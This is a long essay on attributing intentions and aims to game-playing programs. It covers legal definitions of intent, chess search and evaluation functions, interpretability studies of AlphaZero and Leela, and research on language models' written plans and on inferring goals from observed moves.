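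Under Ashton's definitions, however, the program directly intends to lose the queen, because White can't give this mate without losing it. In law, a person who intends a result also directly intends the steps necessary to achieve it. Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption and was still found to have intended to corrupt a public official. Ward and colleagues also want their definition to cover necessary steps. It covers the king's move to h7 but not the loss of the queen, because losing the queen helps White only if the king also comes to h7.

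We might instead call the loss a side effect. Ashton's example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Lawyers say this person obliquely intends the deaths, meaning the deaths are a foreseen and nearly certain side effect of what the person aims at. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton shows that two earlier definitions do not count the bomber as directly intending the deaths, and adds oblique intent to both.

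The law has a good reason to count such side effects as intended, since otherwise the bomber could escape a murder charge, but nobody needs to hold a chess program responsible for losing its queen. To explain why the program made the sacrifice, it is more useful to leave out the loss, because the program made the move in spite of it. Ashton also allows a court to infer an aim when the agent could have acted in a way less likely to cause the result. By this standard, White directly intends to lose the queen because the quiet move would have kept it. Ashton defends the inference because courts cannot see inside a defendant's head, but a programmer can inspect a chess program.

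Ward and colleagues' answer depends on how we describe the event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends both if a single variable covers them. Similarly, if "Black's king captures the queen on h7" is a single outcome, the program intends it, because guaranteeing that outcome allows the rook to give mate.

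We have some reason to describe capturing the queen and exposing the king either as one outcome or as two. A chess program handles the capture as one move, but its evaluation function may score the two effects separately. Describing them separately seems to explain the program's choice better, since one effect raises the score and the other lowers it.

The same difficulty arises in logic. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention should not assume that anyone who intends one thing also intends everything they believe to be equivalent to it. In our position, Black's king will reach h7 on the next move if and only if it takes the queen there. Under that assumption, a program playing Black that recognizes this and intends to take the queen must also intend to move its king to h7.

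### When the mate is beyond the horizon

Suppose now that the program searches only two plies. The search stops after Black's king takes the queen, before it reaches the mate, so the program has to score that position with its evaluation function. White has lost a queen (−9) and won a pawn (+1), but the function adds 10 for an exposed enemy king. The sacrifice therefore scores +2 and the quiet move still scores 0, so the program plays the sacrifice, as before.

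If the exposed king were guaranteed, the quiet move would score 10, so the program intends to expose the king. If the loss of the queen were guaranteed instead, the quiet move would score −9, so the program does not intend to lose the queen. It does not intend to win the pawn either, because guaranteeing the pawn would raise the quiet move's score only to 1, and guaranteeing the exposed king is sufficient without the pawn.

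A program with a two-ply search does not intend the mate, even though any program would accept a quiet move that came with a guaranteed mate. The test fixes each outcome at the value it has after the chosen move in the agent's own model, and in a two-ply search neither move leads to mate, so there is no mate to guarantee. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

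So the program can intend the high score that comes from exposing the king, but not the mate that follows. Someone who reads the score as a belief about winning can say that the program intends to win, but not that it intends to win in this way. On its next turn, the rook move is only one ply away, so the program sees the mate and intends it. But Ashton requires us to judge intent at the time of the action, so we can't attribute this later intention to the sacrifice. A spectator who saw only the moves would probably say that the program had planned the mate all along.

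### Impossible positions and free opponents

To apply the test, we have to imagine Black's king on h7 after a quiet move, but Black has a pawn there. If we remove the pawn, the rook gives mate on h5, but if we move the pawn to h6, it blocks the rook. If the quiet move leaves White's queen on d3, the position is also illegal, because the queen would be attacking the king on h7 with White to move. The value of +1 therefore depends on how we complete an impossible position, and the definition doesn't specify how to do this.

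We don't have this problem with the mate itself, since we can replace the result of the game with a win. Fixing an event in the middle of a game is harder because other events depend on it. In practice, we can look for a similar legal position in which the king is already exposed, and see whether the program still prefers to sacrifice. This test is less reliable the more the two positions differ.

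Another difficulty is that Black usually has a choice of replies. We can treat the capture in the sacrifice as an effect of White's move because Black has only one legal reply. In law, another person's voluntary act can break the chain of causation, but Ashton leaves this out of the definitions because it is hard to represent in a causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their framework can include a variable for each agent's action, but they define intention for only one agent.

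To decide which outcomes a program intends, we can use the replies its search assumes the opponent will make. Suppose White sets a trap that wins if Black makes a mistake and otherwise draws. A minimax search assumes that Black never makes the mistake, so the program can't intend to trap Black, even if it happens to choose this move over others that also draw. If a program instead gives Black's two replies equal weight, and counts a win as 1 and a draw as 0, it values the trap at 0.5 and a safe drawing move at 0. It prefers the trap only because Black may make the mistake, so by Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to win in the cases where Black does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner might prefer to say that it hopes to win.

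### Is the principal variation a plan?

Ward and colleagues' test concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention to do something in the future. Before the sacrifice, the three-ply search gives a principal variation in which the queen takes on h7, the king takes the queen and the rook moves to h5. Suppose we guarantee that the rook reaches h5 after the quiet move, with Black's pawn still on h7, and that the game is still a draw. By this test, the program does not sacrifice its queen in order to get its rook to h5. This seems right, but we also want to know whether, when it gives up the queen, it already intends to move the rook.

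Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. According to the abstract of his later *Rational Planning Agency*, such plans settle questions about the future, raise further questions about means, rule out some solutions and guide action. A human player who has decided to attack along the h-file stops considering whether to attack there and works out how to get a rook there. She rejects an exchange of rooks because it would spoil the attack. Her plan can leave many moves undecided, but it has to be fairly stable, or she will have to start again every turn.

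In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned these roles into a formal theory that specifies when an agent may give up a goal. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises their idea of intention as "choice with commitment". It adds that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed and need not intend every side effect they expect.

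A principal variation is more detailed than a human plan, but it has less effect on later choices. Suppose the program is playing White and the variation includes a rook move to d7 on its next turn. When that turn comes, the new search gives the rook move 0.40 and a king move 0.41. The program will move the king, because nothing in the ordinary minimax procedure favours a move for having been in the earlier line. Someone who intended to move the rook might also change her mind, but usually not for such a small gain. The later moves in the principal variation are therefore better understood as forecasts, which the search produces in the same way for White as for Black.

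This lack of commitment is usually an advantage. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed their planning architecture for agents with limited resources that can't constantly reconsider their plans. A program that can search millions of positions each turn has less need to stick to its earlier decisions, and a new search that starts two plies later can correct mistakes in the old one.

The rook endgame described earlier is an exception, because a program that scores all winning moves equally may never give mate. A player would win by working out one way of forcing mate, with an answer to each of Black's replies, and keeping to it. The program would also win if its scores took into account the distance to mate, and it would then need no commitment from one turn to the next.

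One might object that if the program's code and search time are fixed and it uses no random numbers, it is already committed, because its move in every future position is determined. Ashton suggests that an algorithm with a fixed policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation, has arguably committed itself to future actions. Ward and colleagues similarly say that their definition captures commitment because it applies to the choice of a whole policy. But a chess program's search chooses a move, not a policy. The program's future moves, even if fixed, may also differ from those in the principal variation, because later searches will have more information. If the fixed policy means that the program intends its later moves, then it often intends moves that no search has yet found.

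Intentions can also be attributed from a whole series of moves. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) measures how close an agent's policy is, in each situation, to the best policy for reaching a proposed goal, and takes a weighted average along the agent's path. A program that makes steady progress towards mate would score highly, whether it keeps to one plan or searches again every turn. A high score may be good evidence of a lasting aim, but not of commitment in Bratman's sense.

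### What intentions do besides choosing

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell lists nine functions and properties that intentions have in our everyday understanding of people and compares them with AlphaGo. He groups them under planning, action and control, and says that both the list and the comparison are incomplete.

| Group | Functions and properties of intentions | Bridewell's view of AlphaGo |
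|---|---|---|
| Planning | Storing the results of deliberation; committing to future action; coordinating with one's future self | Commits only to the current move |
| Action | Having the skill to carry out the intention; being able to report it; reporting it clearly and truthfully | Has the skill, and its move is also its report |
| Control | Representing the action at several levels; guiding and monitoring it; having conditions that trigger it | No obvious counterpart |

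Bridewell's example of a trigger is a dieter who decides in advance to skip dessert when ordering at a restaurant. He says AlphaGo has nothing like this and makes each move in isolation.

Some programs come closer to the list than this, because they store some results of deliberation. Many chess engines have an opening book, which contains moves to play in particular positions. Engines also commonly keep scores from earlier searches, and a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search can keep the part of the tree that the game has reached. But the stored scores only save time or guide the new search, and don't give the program a reason to keep to an earlier decision. An opening book does fix future moves, but usually the programmer did the deliberating.

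AlphaGo's report is also very limited, because the move shows what AlphaGo is doing but not its purpose. We can see more when an engine displays its principal variation, which includes the rook move that is supposed to follow the queen sacrifice. But the engine may play something else on the next turn, so the line will often be untrue if we read it as a statement of intention, whereas a forecast would merely have been wrong.

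Bridewell does not consider the missing functions a defect in AlphaGo, since it beat its human opponents without them. He thinks a program would need more of them if it had to explain why it placed a particular stone by referring to its own deliberation.

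## What can be attributed to a program that learned its evaluation?

In a program that uses Shannon's formula, the formula is the standard the programmer chose, the function stored in the program, and the quantity the search maximises at its horizon. When a program learns its evaluation, these are three separate things. The programmer specifies a training target for the network's output to match. Training then produces a function that matches the target more or less closely, and nobody writes that function down. When the program plays, its search combines the function's outputs and uses a further rule to choose a move.

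### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's network has a value head, which produces the estimate v, and a policy head, which produces the move probabilities. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how both develop from random starting weights. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move, while a training process draws positions from recent games and adjusts the network. Each adjustment moves v towards the result of the game and the policy's probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. A full run makes a million adjustments, and the self-play program switches to the latest network after every 1,000.

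Suppose the network assigns v = 0.3 to a position, the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on a rook move, and the program loses the game. The targets for this position are −1 for v and 0.75 for the rook move's probability. The adjustment will lower v. It may also make the network more likely to suggest the rook move, even though the program played it and lost.

Neither target rewards the network for winning. A value head that correctly predicted every loss would match its target perfectly. The program plays to win only because the search favours moves with a high v for the player whose turn it is. If a programmer reversed that preference and left the network alone, the program would use the same estimates to try to lose. This is better evidence for the belief reading than a hand-written formula can provide. The network seems to supply beliefs about who will win, and the desire to win, if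 there is one, comes from the search.

| What we look at | In AlphaZero | Attribution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training target for v | Results of self-play games | The network tries to predict who will win |
| Learned function | v for any position, familiar or not | The program wants whatever raises v |
| Rule for choosing a move | Most visits, which go mainly to moves with a high average | The program tries to win, as far as it can tell |

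These attributions can conflict. Suppose that in nearly all the training games, a player with a knight on the sixth rank won. The network might then give a high v to any position with such a knight, even one where it does no good. We could say that the program wants to win and is wrong about the knight, or that it wants the knight there. We had the same choice with material, but a programmer could at least tell us why she included it in her formula, whereas nobody decided to reward knights on the sixth rank.

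The training target also depends partly on the network. In 80% of self-play games, the program resigns when its value head gives it an expected score of 5% or less (v ≤ −0.9). If the value head wrongly scores a type of position that low, the resigned games are recorded as losses, which seem to confirm the error. The program plays the other 20% of games to the end, which gives training a chance to correct the error.

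### Human concepts in AlphaZero

We can't read AlphaZero's network as we read Shannon's weights. Researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the values of many chess concepts for each position. Some concepts, such as mobility and king safety, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and another 116 covered features such as forks and pins. The researchers then tried to predict each concept's value from the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, using simple weighted sums called probes. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training.

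Many of the probes worked well. By 64,000 training steps, a probe placed after the tenth of the network's 20 layers could account for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it, or the probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies the concept. The researchers acknowledge that they measured correlation, not causation.

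They also tried to predict v itself from the concepts. Material began to matter first, at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. The weights for the pieces settled near the values given in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had not seen these results when he compared games between versions from different stages. He thought the version at 32,000 steps tended to underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version at 64,000.

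AlphaZero's training target stayed the same throughout, so if we attribute aims from the target, it always had the same aim and became better at achieving it. If we attribute aims from the learned function instead, it wanted material at first and later also wanted a safe king. Kramnik's comment fits the first description, since he treats the earlier version's play as a misjudgement.

In 12 of the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish runs an extra search for captures, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for this. The difference doesn't show that AlphaZero cares more about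 capturing queens, because to compare what two programs value, we have to know how their searches use the scores.

There may also be no human word for some of what affects v. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. It describes extracting new concepts from the network and giving four leading grandmasters examples to study. It also mentions a difference in motivation between AlphaZero and humans, because AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. But AlphaZero learns from the results of games against itself, so v estimates how a game between two players like AlphaZero would end. A trap that would catch most people but not AlphaZero would therefore add little to v.

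### Look-ahead inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for something closer to a plan. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) without its search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

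In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on the changed version. They then copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original position.

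When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell on average by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. They also found a component that often passes information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

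Unlike the study of AlphaZero, Jenner and colleagues' study changed the network's activations and observed the effect on its choice of move. This gives us some reason to say that the network gives up the knight in order to play the rook to h4, even though no search has examined that line. The evidence covers only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and the study did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network seems to consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

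### A solution the network finds and does not play

The network can represent a winning line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each layer of the same network directly to the policy head, to see which move the network would choose without the remaining layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", including only those in which the network finds the rest of the solution once the first move has been played.

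Most of the solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Its look-ahead still seemed to be working, because when the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects.

The rest of the program favoured the solution. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The search that produces training targets gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits. These positions had probably never come up in training, but if they had, the policy head would have been trained to play the solution.

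Sandmann and colleagues think the network has learned a preference for safe play that is sensible in most positions but sometimes keeps it from playing a winning sacrifice. They tested this by shifting the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it now failed some it had solved before. They used Stockfish's terms to represent safety and don't know exactly how the network produces the preference.

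An attribution to Leela has to specify whether it is about the policy network or the whole engine, because they would play different moves in the same position. Saying that Leela wants safety more than it wants to win describes the policy head's choices in these puzzles, but it would mislead anyone playing against the full program, which finds the sacrifices if it has enough time to search. A preference for safe moves may also be only a rule of thumb about how to win.

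### Can a program intend without planning?

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can act with intent even if it never plans. They discuss model-free agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. After training, such an agent looks up an action for each situation without predicting what will follow. They compare this to intuitive thinking in people, who can act intentionally out of habit, and quote Davidson's remark that we can't suppose someone deliberates every time he acts intentionally.

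Ashton and Franklin draw on two tests by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. According to the first, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This test doesn't require a plan. A reward for winning could count as wanting to win, and if training made a move more likely because it tended to lead to wins, the agent might count as acting on a belief. They concede that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

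In Duff's second test, the failure test applied earlier to the queen sacrifice, failure depends on the agent's point of view at the time of the action. For agents that estimate the value of situations, Ashton and Franklin suggest a test based on disappointment.

Suppose a network with only a policy head, which maps positions to moves, plays the same sacrifice, in which White's queen takes on h7 to draw out Black's king. The network might give the queen move a probability of 0.8, but this output doesn't specify what would count as failure. Its probabilities on the next turn will also add up to 1, whether White is about to give checkmate or has lost a queen for nothing, so Duff's second test gives no result.

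A value head's output, v, can be used to test for an intention. Suppose v is 0.9 after the king takes the queen, but −0.8 in a similar position where a black knight on f8 has taken the queen and the king is still on h8. The sacrifice fails if the king doesn't come out, so by this test the program intends to draw it out. But if the program plays straight from the policy head, v plays no part in its choice of move. In most of the forgotten puzzles, v is higher after a move other than the one the network plays. If v represents how things look to the program, it chooses moves that already look like mistakes to it. The test was meant for agents whose standard of success also guides their actions, and this network may not be one.

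Ashton and Franklin end by suggesting, more cautiously, that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only together with the environment it trained in. This lets us use the agent's history to decide what a move is for. Suppose, though, that someone copies a trained network's choices into a dictionary of moves like the one Shannon imagined, and someone else fills in an identical dictionary by luck. On this view, oddly, only the first dictionary would have intentions, even though both would always play the same moves.

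Leela's policy network does not quite fit their description of a model-free agent. It was trained to match the visit counts from an earlier network's searches, with no separate reward for winning. In the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied, it does more than look up a move, since information about a later move affects its choice. We don't have to stretch the idea of belief as far for this network as for an agent that predicts nothing.

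### Language models that write out their plans

Language models can also play board games, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer, including lines such as "if I play here, they must block there". A written plan looks like better evidence of an aim than anything we could find in a chess network's activations, provided the model acts on the plan.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested planning in language models with a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is less common online than chess, so the models were less likely to be relying on memory. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against each other. The researchers could read the full reasoning of 14 of them, and used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces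 of reasoning into search trees. In a sample of 140, these trees closely matched ones drawn up by a person.

The models looked ahead between 1 and 3.5 plies on average, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no significant difference to how often a model won.

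To find out which parts of the trees affected the moves, they fitted an evaluation function to each of 13 models. The function counted patterns such as two or three in a row for each side and added points for pieces near the centre. They then compared several ways of using its scores. A full-tree version scored the ends of the written lines and passed the scores back by minimax, while a myopic version scored only the position right after each candidate move.

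The two versions can predict different moves. Suppose the choice is between P, which scores 4 immediately but 1 after the opponent's best reply, and Q, which scores 2 both times. The probability of choosing P is e^V(P) / (e^V(P) + e^V(Q)), where V is the score the version uses. This probability is 0.88 in the myopic version and 0.27 in the full-tree version.

The myopic version predicted the moves better for every model. On turns where the two versions disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. A third version could give the deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best weight was close to 0 for every model. When the researchers used a more general set of patterns, the myopic version still fitted better, but the best fit for three models gave the deeper positions some weight, up to 0.44.

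Chen and colleagues also edited the written reasoning of three models and had the models choose again. Deleting the final decision almost never changed the move. When the researchers also deleted everything about the chosen move, the choice changed in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When they put back only the paragraphs that mentioned no later moves, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases, and restoring deeper analysis made little further difference.

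So the models do use what they write, but mostly the part about the immediate move. If a model writes that it will play on one square, force a block and then win on another, we can't assume that it chose the first square to set up the win. By Ward and colleagues' test, the model intends the later win only if that win affects its choice of move, and these results suggest that it usually doesn't. Winning may still be the model's goal. Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often gets them wrong, and a player who distrusts her own calculations might do the same.

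The editing experiment may underestimate the effect of the deeper analysis. A paragraph that calls a move strong without mentioning any replies could still contain a conclusion that the model reached by considering replies, and restoring the paragraph would restore that conclusion too. The study also covers only one game, and the models it fitted date from 2025, so later models may use their plans more.

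## Can the aim be worked out from the moves alone?

If we have only the record of a program's games, we have to work backwards from the moves to an evaluation function and a search depth that would have produced them.

Suppose a program playing White uses its knight to take a pawn that another pawn defends. Black recaptures, so White has lost a knight for a pawn, but the recapture opens a file for White's rook. Perhaps the program wanted the pawn and missed the recapture, or perhaps it saw the recapture and cared more about the open file. These are rival attributions, meaning that both predict the move we saw. They differ about what the program wants and how far it looks ahead, and a mistake about one can offset a mistake about the other.

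### Fitting the weights at each depth

Suppose the program's evaluation function is m × material + o × open lines, where material is White's lead in pawns and open lines is the number of open files with a white rook on them. We don't know the weights m and o. Each time the program prefers a capture to a quiet move that changes neither feature, we learn something about the weights, but what we learn depends on how deeply we assume the program searches.

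| Observed capture | If the program looks one ply ahead | If it looks two plies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defended pawn, recapture opens a file for the rook | m > 0 | o > 2m |
| Defended pawn, no rooks on the board | m > 0 | m < 0 |
| Undefended pawn | m > 0 | m > 0 |

The capture in the top row is consistent with either search depth. A one-ply program counts only the extra pawn, while a two-ply program calculates that it will be two pawns down, so it must value the open file at more than two pawns. Without rooks, the open file is worth nothing, so a two-ply program would take the pawn only if its evaluation favoured losing material. But such a program would not have taken the undefended pawn. No set of weights can therefore explain all three captures at two plies, though any positive m explains them at one.

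This result depends on the features we allowed. If we don't require a knight to be worth three pawns, a two-ply program that values a pawn at 3 and a knight at 1 would also make all three captures. We could rule this out if we saw the program take a knight in a position where it could take either a knight or a pawn for nothing.

Carmel and Markovitch (1994) automated this kind of fitting in *The M* Algorithm*. They wanted a program to adapt to its opponent, whereas an ordinary minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. They described the opponent's strategy by its search depth and its evaluation function. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of such methods, explains how the learning works. The learner takes a set of positions and the moves the opponent chose in them. For each possible depth, it adjusts a starting set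 of weights until no adjustment improves the fit. It then selects the depth and weights that best describe the opponent's moves.

Carmel and Markovitch reported that a few examples were enough to learn a model that agreed almost perfectly with the opponent. But the opponent's strategy was fixed, and the learner's feature list included all the features the opponent used. Albrecht and Stone classify the method as assuming a deterministic opponent whose behaviour doesn't change. A program like Samuel's, which adjusted its weights as it gained experience, would not meet that condition.

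Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so even perfect agreement about moves would not determine the size of the weights. A different list of features might fit just as well if its features usually occur on the board together with the original ones. Albrecht and Stone describe a related method by Chajewska and colleagues, in which the observed play narrows down the possible utility functions but leaves more than one. The researchers then choose among the remaining functions using a prior, a judgement about which were more likely to begin with.

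A program that uses a model of its opponent can do worse than one without if the model is wrong. *Nosce Hostem* (Donkers 2003), a thesis on search with opponent models, gives an example in which ordinary minimax guarantees a score of 7. If the program has the right model of its opponent's evaluation function, it can play a different move and expect 8, because the opponent will choose a reply that the program rates as weak. But if the opponent evaluates positions as the program does, it will choose the better reply and the program will score 6. According to *online papers*, an annotated list of research on game programs, Carmel and Markovitch's earlier experiments with tic-tac-toe and checkers showed that overestimating the opponent's strength is harmful.

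Some researchers in this field described an opponent's unexpectedly weak replies as errors. Donkers objected that the word is appropriate only if the program judging the replies is omniscient, since otherwise they are only moves that the judging program's evaluation function ranks lower. The same caution applies to the knight. When we say that the program missed the recapture, we assume that an open file isn't worth two pawns. That is usually true, but in some positions a strong player would give up the knight on purpose.

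### How much one move tells us

The table treats the program as deterministic, so a single move can rule out an attribution. If the program sometimes chooses at random, or if we are unsure of its exact weights, each attribution only makes a move more or less likely. We can then use Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior probability of each attribution by the probability of the observed move under that attribution, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

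Suppose we give each of the two explanations of the knight's capture a probability of 0.5. In positions where the recapture opens a file for the rook, both explanations make the capture likely, say 0.9. After one capture, multiplying gives 0.45 for each, so the probabilities are still 0.5. Even a hundred such captures would leave them unchanged, so we would know very well what the program does in these positions without having learned anything about why it does it.

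Suppose the players have exchanged all their rooks, bishops and queens, so open lines are worthless. A program that aims to win pawns and misses recaptures will take a defended pawn with probability 0.9, while one that aims to open lines and sees recaptures will take it with probability 0.1. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one capture raises the probability of the first to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. A capture in another such position raises it to 0.405/(0.405 + 0.005), or about 0.988.

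So a test position in which the two explanations predict different moves is more useful than any number of positions in which they agree. But the 0.988 depends on several judgements. If we had known that the program usually searches deeply, we might have given the oversight a starting probability of only 0.1, and two captures would have raised it to 0.9. The 0.988 also assumes that the second capture is new evidence. A deterministic program makes the same move every time we show it the same position, so we can't count repetitions.

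The 0.1 is itself an assumption about the program's evaluation function. A programmer might have written a term that counts open files whether or not any rooks are left. A program with this term might take the pawn in our test position even though its search included the recapture, and we would wrongly conclude that the search had missed it.

Albrecht and Stone call this approach type-based reasoning because it assumes the other player is one of several known types. They say it can often identify the right type after only a few observations, if that type or a sufficiently similar one is on the list. Our list has only two types and omits the program that values pawns above knights, which would also take the pawn with a probability of 0.9 in every position above. If we start with equal probabilities for all three explanations, then after two captures in the test positions, this program and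 the oversight each have a probability of just under a half. If we leave the program out, the same two captures make us 98.8% sure of the oversight, even if the oversight never happened.

### Assuming the aim and inferring the effort

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to decide in advance what the players want. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assumed that people playing chess want to win and used their moves to infer how much they compute.

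Researchers often model imperfect players by assuming that they choose better moves more often, with some random noise. In this model, the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse the chosen move is, not on how hard the mistake is to see. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. An agent choosing between an orange star and a blue one goes to the orange star. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. The values of the two stars haven't changed, so the noise model can't explain the difference. An agent that wants the orange star but searches only a limited distance would behave like this.

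Their own model doesn't have this difficulty, because it includes a budget for the amount of search. In chess, the budget is the number of positions that Monte Carlo tree search adds to its tree before it stops. To fit the model, they need to know what the search would choose at every budget. They can find this out in a single run, since a search that reaches 100 positions passes through all the smaller budgets.

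They first trained a network on about 6 million moves from human games to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then kept the evaluation fixed and used about 75,000 more moves to estimate budgets for players grouped by their own rating, their opponent's rating or the time allowed for the game.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Network alone, without search | 42.06% |
| Search with the same budget for everyone | 43.64% |
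| Budgets inferred by player's rating | 44.17% |

Inferring the budgets improves the result by only about half a percentage point, but the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in slower games. We know without looking at any moves that people have more time to think in slower games, so the last pattern is some independent evidence that the budgets measure thinking.

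The budgets can't be evidence that the players want to win, since Jacob and colleagues assumed this from the start. Suppose a strong player deliberately leaves pieces undefended to let a child win. The model can attribute her moves only to how much she searched, so it will probably assign her a small budget. If we had assumed that she always searches deeply, we might have concluded that she wanted to lose.

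Jacob and colleagues inferred agents' aims and search depths together in artificial mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. They knew the form of the agents' heuristic because they had written it. Their model recovered the search depths almost perfectly, but it predicted only 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noise model. They suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. The agents also chose with some randomness, so no model could have predicted every move. Still, if the researchers are right about the errors, the aims were harder to recover than the search depths, even in this favourable case.

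### Fitting both to human players

In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues published *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, which uses four in a row, the game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. They fitted to people's moves both a heuristic, which is a weighted sum of patterns on the board, and a tree search, which repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best. The model also allows for players overlooking patterns. According to the fitted models, more expert players planned further ahead.

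The knight problem also arises when a player fails to block three in a row, because the player may have overlooked the threat or may not consider it important. With a model of this structure, we can often distinguish the two, since a player who gives threats a low weight should regularly ignore them, while one who occasionally overlooks a threat should block most of them. This assumes that a player's weights stay the same from one turn to the next.

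Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested the model's predictions of how long people took to move and where they looked, so the evidence for the model does not come from moves alone. This additional evidence is valuable because two explanations that predict the same move may predict different eye movements. For example, a player who looks at the square from which her opponent could recapture is less likely to have missed the recapture.

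Jacob and colleagues say that this study, like others, makes strong assumptions about how people plan, and they think these assumptions limit its use with real-world data. Their own framework allows for different planning methods, but they still had to choose one for each game.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 games, most of which the players had never seen. Its model of a beginner looks only one move ahead. The model scores each move by how much it helps the player towards the goal and how much it hinders the opponent, then chooses with some randomness. The paper reports that this model generally captures how beginners choose their moves.

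In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games and, without playing them, estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers simulated a few games between two copies of the beginner model and compared the results with these estimates. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in the estimates, about as much as the noise in people's answers allowed. A model with a search depth of about five and a more sophisticated evaluation function accounted for 65%, and random play for 47%.

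Collins and colleagues assumed that players understand the goal in the rules and pursue it. They partly tested this by removing the goal from the model, which made its predictions worse. This suggests that people consider the goal when they imagine how a game will go, but it doesn't rule out other aims that usually lead to the same moves, such as making long lines because they look impressive.

### When even every possible move is not enough

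We could decide between the two explanations of the knight's capture by finding a position where they predict different moves. But in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that other competing explanations remain even if we know what an agent would do in every situation. They described an agent as a reward, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Many different pairs of reward and planner lead to the same behaviour.

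Suppose we know the move π(s) that a program would play in every position s. We could explain its play in any of these ways:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for playing π(s), 0 for any other move | Always chooses the move with the highest reward |
| −1 for playing π(s), 0 for any other move | Always chooses the move with the lowest reward |
| 0 for every move | Ignores the reward and plays π(s) |

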